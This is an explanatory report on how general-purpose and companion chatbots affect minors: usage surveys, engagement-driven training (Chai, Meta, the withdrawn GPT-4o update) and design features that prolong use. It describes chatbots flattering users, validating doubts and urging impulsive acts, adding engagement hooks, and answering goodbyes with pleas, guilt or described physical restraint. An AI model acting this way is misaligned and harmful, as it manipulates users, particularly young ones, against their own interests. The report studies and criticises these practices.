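# Child safety in general-purpose AI chatbots: engagement-driven design, dependency and age assurance

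## Young people's use of chatbots and the terms needed to discuss it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers in ordinary language and can keep a conversation going for as long as the user likes. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI are general-purpose chatbots, which help with many kinds of request, such as fractions, a cover letter or a family quarrel. A smaller group of companies markets companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, as a source of friendship, romance or emotional support. Minors (people under 18) use both types.

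Chatbot makers, like most makers of consumer apps, track how much people use the product and whether they return. This raises the questions of whether designing chatbots to keep people talking makes young users dependent on them, and which of the protective measures tried by companies, parents and legislatures work. Two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, died after long involvement with Character.AI and ChatGPT respectively, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into chatbot makers.

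### How many minors use chatbots, and which ones

The firmest American figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that takes no policy positions. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, report on 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 who answered Pew's questions in September and October 2025. The sample came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits mainly by drawing home addresses at random, which makes it much better than a poll of whoever clicks on a link. Of these teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. About three in ten did so every day, and 16% several times a day or almost constantly. (Roughly three quarters visited YouTube daily, so chatbots had some way to go.)

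ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot in the same survey. Some 59% of teenagers said they used it, compared with 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI, 14% for Copilot, 9% for Character.AI and 3% for Claude. Character.AI use was twice as common among teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year (14%) as among those in richer households (7%).

Many children start using chatbots well before 13, the minimum age officially required by the most popular ones. In March 2026, a polling firm questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media, an American research and advocacy organisation. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of them had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Common Sense Media's research director describes a separate survey by the organisation in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or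 companion* (2026), which puts the figure for the younger group at nearly half. This figure is probably lower because the second survey concerned free time, which excludes classroom use. Even so, that survey found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion.

The second survey also gives some reason to doubt that young people in general are strongly attached to chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. When asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of 9- to 12-year-olds chose YouTube. The Institute suggests that children may see a chatbot as just a tool, like a search engine, or may feel uneasy about using it. It has no data to choose between these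 explanations. Neither rules out a strongly attached minority, which an average over all users would hide.

Figures from other countries look broadly similar. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 and found that 64% had used a chatbot, according to the summary in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young people and human-like AI. ChatGPT led there too, at 43%, while Gemini reached 32% and Snapchat's My AI 31%. My AI's share matters because it sits inside an app that teenagers already use to talk to friends. Weekly use is naturally lower, at 30% of British 8- to 17-year-olds for stand-alone services such as ChatGPT, according to Nominet's *AI and young people's Everyday lives*. In Brazil, 46% of teenagers use chatbots every day, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create,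 and Connect* (2026).

### What they use them for

American teenagers use chatbots mostly to look things up and to get help with schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, found that 57% had used them to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots. About half said their teenager did, compared with 64% of teenagers who said so themselves.

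The surveys differ widely on emotional use, though. In the March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, compared with Pew's 12% of all teenagers, even though the Common Sense sample included nine-year-olds, who do this less than teenagers. Real growth over the six months between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. A girl who asks ChatGPT what to do about a friend who has stopped replying has discussed a personal problem, though she may well not think of it as getting emotional support.

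Of the AI users in the Common Sense survey, 13% discussed feelings or problems with AI at least weekly, and 14% did so less than once a month. When the interviewers asked whom they would turn to first about such things, 56% of all the children named a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

Headlines obscure these distinctions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reported for American public radio in October that four in five teenagers used chatbots for those purposes. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) also grouped homework with being stressed, lonely or anxious. A figure that combines homework with comfort doesn't show how many teenagers seek comfort. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity concerned with youth violence, gives a narrower and more relevant finding in the title of *One in four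 teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*. That figure falls between Pew's and Common Sense Media's, as one might expect from a question whose wording falls between theirs.

### Why the figures for "companions" range so widely

The most quoted figure in this field is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), an earlier Common Sense Media report based on a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. About five months later, Pew found that only 9% used Character.AI. Pew did not ask about Replika, Nomi and the other companion apps, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but these smaller apps seem unlikely to account for the difference.

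The 72% figure depends largely on the definition of a companion. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". This included Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them that way, but Robb and Mann excluded homework helpers. The figure therefore measures a kind of use, whatever the product. It may also be too high. Michael Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ChatGPT in general, despite being given the definition, though he thought the true number was still large. Among the teenagers who had used companions, about a third had done so for social interaction and somewhat more than one in ten for emotional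 support or mental health advice. These smaller shares are a better guide to what most people picture as a "companion".

Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) states that 96% of respondents to a British survey had used at least one of 31 listed applications as a companion. According to the description of the data, *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* (2026), all 1,009 respondents, aged 13 to 18, were companion users to begin with, so the 96% is not a share of British teenagers as a whole. The survey is useful for learning what such users do (52% had confided in an AI about something important or serious at least once), but it cannot show how many of them there are.

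The figure is much lower under a narrow definition. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a study of public attitudes, found that 20.2% of respondents had ever used an AI companion, and gave character-based platforms such as Replika as the example. The respondents were adults, so age may explain part of the drop. Even so, a figure for "companion use" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts ChatGPT.

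### Two kinds of product, one kind of use

In *Talking to machines* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, makes the usual distinction between companions, which companies present as sources of connection and friendship, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which they present as tools for tasks, information and learning. It adds that the boundary is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction. A chatbot that remembers a user's exam last week and asks how it went behaves much like a companion, even if its maker calls it an assistant. A user can also turn to the same ChatGPT account for help with chemistry and for support after a break-up.

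The Virginia Division of Legislative Services argues in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* that laws gain nothing meaningful by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features. This is persuasive as a rule for protecting users, since a lonely fourteen-year-old needs the same protection on either product. It is less persuasive as a rule for interpreting research. A companion app typically opens with a character who has a name and a personality, and its customers came looking for one. A finding about them may not hold for the much larger number of people who opened ChatGPT for help with homework, so applying it to them needs justification.

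### Training, and four terms

Every product named so far runs on a large language model, which is first trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. The company then trains it to converse, in part using human ratings. People compare or score possible replies, a second model is trained to predict their ratings, and further training makes replies with high predicted ratings more likely. The raters' preferences therefore shape how the chatbot talks to everyone.

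*Engagement* is how much people use a product. A pupil who asks a chatbot one question about the French Revolution and closes the app adds little to the company's engagement figures. If she keeps typing for ninety minutes, she adds much more, even if she never finishes her essay. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 100 teenagers try a chatbot on 1 September and 40 of them open it again 30 days later, its 30-day retention is 40%.

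*Dependency* means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms their sleep, education, relationships or wellbeing. A boy who happily spends two hours a night building a game with Claude's help is a heavy user but not necessarily dependent. He would fit the definition if he kept resolving to stop at eleven, was still talking to the chatbot at three and had begun to miss school. In the March 2026 survey, one in five young AI users told Common Sense Media that a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard. That answer is relevant to whether they would find it hard to reduce their use, but not to whether that use harms them.

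*Age assurance* means any method of finding out whether a user is above or below a given age, such as software that estimates age from a photo of the user's face. Companies set different minimum ages. In mid-2025, OpenAI's was 13 and Anthropic's was 18, according to Axios. Yet 3% of the teenagers in Pew's survey that autumn used Anthropic's Claude, and a minimum age that relies on users to state their own age mainly excludes those who answer truthfully.

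### Why adolescents may be more susceptible

Developmental psychologists have long described adolescents as especially sensitive to reward and to other people's opinions. The brain's response to both sharpens around puberty, while the capacity for planning and restraint continues to mature into the twenties. Teenagers are also working out who they are, largely by trying things out on their friends and seeing how they react. A chatbot is available at any hour, tends to agree and will not repeat secrets to classmates, so it might have a stronger hold on a 15-year-old than on a 40-year-old. That comparison is inferred from developmental research that grew out of work on topics such as peer pressure and risk-taking, well before software could hold a conversation.

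Direct evidence is only starting to appear. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents and parents chose between a warm, "relational" chatbot style and a "transparent" one that was open about being a machine. Most of both groups preferred the relational style, but adolescents did so more often than parents (66.8% against 53.4%) and chose the transparent style less than half as often (13.8% against 28.8%). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small by the usual statistical standards, and a preference for the relational style does not amount to dependency. The adolescents were also unusually experienced with chatbots, as 94% had used general-purpose ones and 58% had used companion platforms.

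A minority of teenagers give reasons consistent with this. Klein reports that in the 2025 companion survey, 17% said they talked to AI companions because the companions were always available to listen, and 14% because the companions did not judge. Teenagers' beliefs about what they are talking to may also matter. In the Bangor University survey, 77% of British companion users rejected the idea that an AI companion can feel, but 56% thought it can think or understand.

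## How engagement and retention shape a chatbot's training

Paid raters are slow and expensive, but the maker of a popular chatbot has a cheaper source of judgements in its logs. These record whether users answer a reply or close the app, ask for a different version, press the thumbs-up button, and come back the next day. A company can train a model to predict such actions from the text of a reply. Like the model that predicts raters' judgements, this is a *reward model*, which is a model that scores replies. A high score here means that the user will probably stay. The company can use the scores to choose which replies the chatbot sends, or to retrain it. It can also test finished versions of the chatbot on users without scoring replies, and keep the version that brings more of them back.

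### Chai's experiment

Chai Research, whose companion app lets people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, has given the clearest early account of training on user behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-J, on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The company then automatically labelled replies from the app's logs, counting a reply as good if the user wrote back or, under a second scheme, if the user did not request a different reply (a "retry"). It also tried the star ratings that the app asks for on one reply in twenty. Ratings are scarcer because users have to make a judgement, and Chai Research reported 700,000 of them a day, compared with 14 million retries and 6 million ends of conversations.

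From these labels the reward model learned to score a reply in its context. Whenever a user wrote a message, the system generated several replies, scored each one and sent the highest scorer:

$$y^* = \underset{y \,\in\, \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the $N$ candidate replies. The reward model's score, $r(x, y)$, estimates how likely the user is to take the desired action, such as writing back, after seeing reply $y$ in that conversation. "Arg max" selects the candidate with the highest score, $y^*$, which is the only one the user sees. Chai mostly used $N = 4$.

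Suppose a 15-year-old writes at half past eleven on a school night that her friend has ignored her messages all day, and asks whether the friend hates her. The system generates four replies, and the reward model estimates how likely she is to answer each. (The replies and scores are invented.)

| Candidate reply | Score for "will she answer?" |
|---|---|
| She may just be busy. Ask her at school tomorrow, and get some sleep. | 0.38 |
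| There are many reasons why people don't reply to messages. | 0.22 |
| That sounds horrible. Has she done this to you before? | 0.74 |
| You deserve better friends. Shall we work out what she's really thinking? | 0.81 |

If the chatbot sends whichever of the four replies the girl is most likely to answer, it sends the one about deserving better friends. The advice to ask at school and get some sleep is the most useful, but it scores badly because it gives her little reason to write back. A random choice would have given her a one-in-four chance of getting it. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that she should stay up late or think worse of her friend. The question about whether this has happened before also scores well, and a kind adult might ask it. The score measures only how likely she is to answer, not whether a reply shows concern or provokes her.

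Chai checked the method with A/B tests, which randomly assigned users to the chatbot with the reward model or the same chatbot without it and compared what they did. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70% longer with the reward model, and retention after 30 days was more than 30% higher. The retention figure is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would still have been using the app on day 30 without the reward model, about 13 would have been with it.

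The paper's abstract attributes the higher retention to the longer conversations. The thirty-day test, which compared three reward models with no reward model, makes that doubtful.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

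The reward model that increased conversation length the most was the least effective at improving retention. People apparently came back more because the replies disappointed them less often than because the chatbot had prolonged their last conversation. A chatbot can therefore become much better at bringing a child back every day without much change in session length, and a rule aimed only at long sessions would not address this.

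Chai was testing its own product, and the published paper still has "X%" in place of a few figures. But random assignment makes it likely that the reward model caused the rise in retention.

### Meta's training loop

Picking the best of several replies does not change the underlying model, which still has to write the replies that the user never sees. This limited Chai, because doubling the number of candidate replies doubled the computation, and one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%. Larger developers build the preference into the model itself.

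Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters are closer to companion chatbots than to Meta's general-purpose assistant, so the paper is good evidence of what a large developer can do and weaker evidence of what it does to an assistant. The stated goal is to increase two quantities, engagement breadth and engagement depth:

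$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

The group has $n$ users, and the test lasts $D$ periods, such as days. User $i$ was active in $a_i$ of those periods, and $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, such as messages sent. Suppose a week-long test has four users. One is active on all seven days and sends 140 messages, one is active on three days and sends 20, and two never open the app. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 3/7, 0 and 0, or about 0.36. Depth is the average of 140 and 20, or 80, because it counts only the two active users.

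Meta began each round of training by logging users' conversations with the current version, filtering them for privacy and safety, and keeping a varied sample. Trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained its main reward model on the rankings. It trained other models on what users did, including one that estimated whether the user would continue within ten minutes and one that estimated the chance of a thumbs-up. In a step much like Chai's, candidate models then wrote several replies to real messages, and the highest-scoring reply, if it scored well enough, became an example for the next version to imitate. Meta then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. It compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test and, after release, used conversations with the new version for the next round.

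When Meta trained the same model on messages from users of the latest version instead of older messages, depth was 10.6% higher.

Meta released eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them improved engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In the example above, a 19.4% rise would increase the two active users' average from 80 messages a week to about 96.

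The twelfth version was the exception. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, yet depth was 2.9% lower and breadth hardly changed. Training had pushed the model towards emoji-heavy replies that scored well but that people did not find more engaging. Meta responded by keeping the reward model's preference rate below 65% in later versions, which protects the engagement figures from a flawed score but does not limit engagement.

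The paper's safety limits concern content. Automatic classifiers reject unsafe characters, messages and replies, and human reviewers handle uncertain cases. Every new version had to pass both automated checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Nie and colleagues also monitored properties of the replies, including length, emojis, a preachy tone and needless refusals. None of these checks would detect that a user was sleeping less or finding it hard to stop using the chatbot.

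### The GPT-4o update and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

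OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal determines how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also says that users' saved memories can sometimes worsen sycophancy, though it had no evidence that they generally do.

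This early assessment came a week after the release, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Meta's experience makes the explanation more credible. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict the click learns to score flattery highly. They concluded that such signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples.

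GPT-4o was also trained on user signals other than thumbs ratings. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies side by side and asks which is better. According to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quoted by ziyunli in a piece of the same name, OpenAI collected these choices millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on them, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users therefore preferred something other than greater ability. That may have included flattery, but clearer wording, a better length or a friendlier tone would also win such comparisons without raising a science score.

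OpenAI continued the approach. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Magzter's copy of the Journal's report. The report also says that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects, and that training on these signals had greatly increased daily active users.

A chatbot can be trained on live conversations without learning what keeps people talking. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes two ways of training on ordinary chats. One uses a person's follow-up message to rewrite the reply that prompted it. If a pupil asks about the revolution in France, is told about 1789 and replies that she meant 1848, her correction shows what a better reply would have been. This teaches accuracy, and the pupil may well leave sooner.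 The other method scores replies with a reward model that also uses the person's long-term history. Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following. The history-based method seems more exposed to the GPT-4o problem, since a user's history may include a preference for agreement, though the paper's results do not settle this.

### Selection by A/B test

Retention can shape a chatbot even if the company never trains it on user behaviour, because the company may use retention to choose which updates to release. For example, it might test eight updates meant to improve coding or memory that also happen to differ in how warmly they greet people and how often they end on a question. If one brings users back 2% more often, the company releases it and builds the next month's candidates on top of it. This applies Chai's rule to whole models instead of replies. Over many releases, it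 would move the chatbot towards whatever habits bring people back, even if no engineer intended them.

Retention can shape a chatbot's training only if the candidate versions differ in ways that affect whether users return, the tests measure return, and the people in charge let the result decide. OpenAI's April 2025 release appears to meet all three conditions. OpenAI says that its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the syndicated text of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested these on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH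 felt off. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same investigation, the company overruled the team because the tests showed that users kept coming back.

OpenAI's own account matches the employees' on the main points. The company said that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, that it had no specific test for sycophancy, and that it went ahead with the launch because users in the trial seemed to like the model. It said this was the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Its account does not mention users returning daily, a detail that comes from the employees.

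A/B testing alone could hardly teach a chatbot an elaborate strategy for keeping people hooked. A choice between eight versions carries at most three bits of information (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), while training on millions of scored replies carries enormously more. But A/B testing can select among habits that training has already produced, including flattery, which needs no elaborate strategy. HH combined the two, since the update was trained with a new reward signal drawn from users and then had to win a test with users. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the sycophancy came from the reward signal and how much from the test.

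Live tests also limit how many versions a company can compare, because each test takes days and needs a share of the product's users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's method for predicting a version's effect on engagement before any user tries it. The researchers trained a classifier on the logs of a deployed assistant to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They then ran candidate versions on 4,832 saved conversations, scored the replies, and combined the scores with other facts about each version to make the prediction. Meta uses these predictions to decide which training checkpoints (snapshots of a model taken during training) to test live and which system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation) to promote.

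The predictions are useful but far from perfect. Most of these decisions compare models of similar ability. In 78 such comparisons, the system made 42 firm predictions. Of these, 25 matched a clear result in the live test and none contradicted one. For the other 17, the live test showed no clear effect.

Li and colleagues write that engagement "is not user welfare", that tuning a system towards it can reward needlessly prolonged interaction, and that a user's return within six hours doesn't show whether the assistant helped. They therefore want the score used only to choose what to test, with launch decisions based on live experiments and human review. But the live experiments in their study also measured engagement. A version could be screened for engagement twice even if engagement was never used as a reward in training, and human reviewers would probably be the only ones to consider whether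 users were better off.

Leaving aside internal documents alleged in lawsuits, the public evidence on ChatGPT shows that OpenAI trains on users' clicks and preferences, and considers the rate at which users return when choosing between versions. It does not show that OpenAI trains directly on return rates. Repeated testing may have gradually made general-purpose chatbots more habit-forming. This is a reasonable inference from how selection works, but confirming it would require comparing many successive versions, which only the companies could do.

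### What the companies stand to gain, and their reply

ChatGPT subscribers pay monthly, so OpenAI loses revenue when they cancel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that the rate of cancellations remained a problem, and that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Free users also matter, because some later subscribe and advertisers pay to reach an audience.

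Targets of this kind can conflict with safety work. OpenAI had made ChatGPT more cautious after the events of that spring. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025. They said that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and they aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) reports that he postponed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The postponement suggests that OpenAI was willing to delay advertising income to protect its audience, which makes sense for a company that plans to sell advertising later.

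A company's source of income probably affects which kind of engagement it wants. Subscribers on a flat fee pay the same whether they talk for five hours a night or get an answer in five minutes, but the longer conversations cost the company far more. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has more reason to want users to come back than to want them to talk for longer. With advertising, longer conversations become valuable too, because each further message is another chance to show an advertisement. This is an inference from how the two businesses work, not evidence that either has changed how a company trains its chatbot.

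OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* likewise describes ChatGPT as a tool that people rely on every day to get real work done.

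Time spent and return are different measures, as Chai's thirty-day test showed, and OpenAI's statement is compatible with everything reported about HH. A boy who comes back each week with his chemistry homework and leaves when he has finished it is good evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But retention also rises when people return because they find it hard to stay away, and the figure is the same in both cases. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the model every day. Some protested that its successor was cold and discouraged the relationships they had formed. Choosing a favourite model is not dependency, but the number gives some idea of how many people might be strongly attached to one, and all of them counted as successes in the figures for daily return.

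Elon Musk repeatedly urged staff at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, to use a measure called "user active seconds", according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The measure records how long people spend talking to Grok.

### Averages and minors

The main results from Chai and Meta are averages over all users, and Li and colleagues make no claims about subgroups because their data do not separate users by language, place or population. The size of these methods' effect on teenagers is therefore unknown. Developmental research suggests that adolescents are more sensitive to approval than adults. If so, they may respond more to a version that flatters, but an ordinary A/B test would not reveal this.

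Suppose 100 people each use a chatbot on 10 days a month. A new version raises their total from 1,000 days of use to 1,010, which the company sees as a 1% improvement. The increase could come from ten people who each found the chatbot useful on one more day, or from one fourteen-year-old who went from 10 days to 20 while everyone else's use stayed the same. The average would be the same in both cases, so a company judging by that figure alone would release the new version either way.

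## Conversation and product features that prolong use

Chatbots learn habits in training, such as praising the user or ending on a question. Product teams add other features, including memory and notifications. A *dark pattern* is a design feature that steers people against their own intentions. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to chatbot replies that push users towards longer, more frequent or unintended use. Almost every one of these habits and features also has an honest use, which often differs from a dark pattern in its timing or in who asked for it.

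### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot tells a boy that his mediocre poem is extraordinary, or agrees that his friend behaved badly based only on the boy's account of a quarrel. People tend to like those who praise and agree with them, so this gives users a reason to come back. Training chatbots on users' approval encourages sycophancy, as the GPT-4o update showed.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose models for unrequested flattery and eight other behaviours that may foster attachment or prolong use. The researchers collected 969 opening messages, a third from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from such messages. Each model replied, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. On average, the models flattered the user in 54% of the replies checked for flattery. The everyday rate is probably much lower, because the researchers chose messages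 that had already drawn flattery from an older model. Flattery is also hard to judge automatically. Claude agreed with human annotators 70% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

It is harder to establish that flattery keeps people talking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot had attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. The praise may have kept these people talking, but someone already absorbed in a theory will probably both attract more praise and write more, and the logs are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The 19 people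 were also not typical users, and none of the four who gave their age was under 30.

Praise can be useful when it depends on how well the child did. A twelve-year-old who has finally got through a page of fractions should hear that she did well, but only if she would have heard something different after getting them all wrong.

### Closing questions and teasers

After explaining photosynthesis, a general-purpose chatbot will often offer a diagram, a quiz or a summary. The user can accept with one word, and ignoring a question can feel rude. A teaser goes further by withholding information, such as "There's one mistake most students make here. Want to know what it is?"

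Huang and colleagues count both as *engagement hooks*, meaning tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Claude found a hook in 49% of the replies checked for one, and GPT-5.4 in 79% of the same replies. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because human annotators agreed with Claude about hooks 82.5% of the time and with GPT-5.4 only 57.5% of the time. However, that comparison used just 20 replies, and slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict in 14 of 36 cases.

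Hooks occur in real use. The researchers also searched ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply had been clean, and hooks accounted for 126 of the 273 problems they confirmed there. Some users notice them too. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of language models as a source of mental health support, one participant complained that the system "won't let you have the last word", and another compared the questions at the end of every chat to the methods of social media.

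A follow-up question can also be the most helpful part of a reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika in conversations with vulnerable people, criticises the chatbots for asking too few. It treats follow-up questions as the kind of reply most likely to keep a distressed person working through a problem instead of brooding on it, and found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer of them over four weeks. A simple limit on questions would therefore do some harm. A better test is whether a question serves what the user came for. If a girl wants to talk about a quarrel with her friend, "What did you say to her after that?" helps her think about it, while "Shall I compare your star signs?" mostly gives her a reason to stay.

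### Emotional appeals when a user says goodbye

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye with a plea, a reproach or a hint that the user is about to miss something. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) places these chatbots in a line of machines going back to the Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s, because they too ask people to respond to their needs.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the strongest experimental evidence on any feature discussed here, although it concerns companion apps and adults. In three sets of chat logs, people said goodbye to the chatbot in 12% to 23% of conversations, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. A goodbye gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

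The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the chatbots' final replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
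| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps and leaves out Flourish, a wellness app included as a contrast. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that the chatbot would suffer. Another 13% described restraining the user, such as a character grabbing the user's arm. Chai's figure is surprisingly low for a company that had trained its chatbot on whether users write back. Training for engagement evidently doesn't always produce manipulative replies to goodbyes, though Chai may have changed its methods since describing them in 2023.

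De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly assigned reply, which was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
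|---|---|---|
| Neutral good wishes | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for a response | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave it | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative answers kept people in the conversation significantly longer, in the statistical sense, than the neutral one. Time spent rose about sixfold at most. The increase of up to 14 times given in the abstract is closer to the rise in the number of messages.

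The most effective reply to a goodbye was also one of the mildest. The chatbot said only that it had "one more thing" to say first, and people stayed to find out what it was. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use under any of the tactics. Some people replied in anger, and many replied out of politeness. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving.

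A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated it. The plea and the physical restraint made them much more inclined to say they would stop using such an app, but the hint did not. The tactic that kept people longest therefore did no measurable harm to the company's reputation, and customer complaints seem unlikely to end its use.

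These experiments measured use only in the ten minutes after the goodbye, so they do not show whether anyone came back the next day. A clingy farewell might lengthen a conversation but make the user less likely to return. A delay of a minute and a half is also short, though a 14-year-old trying to go to bed may face it every night.

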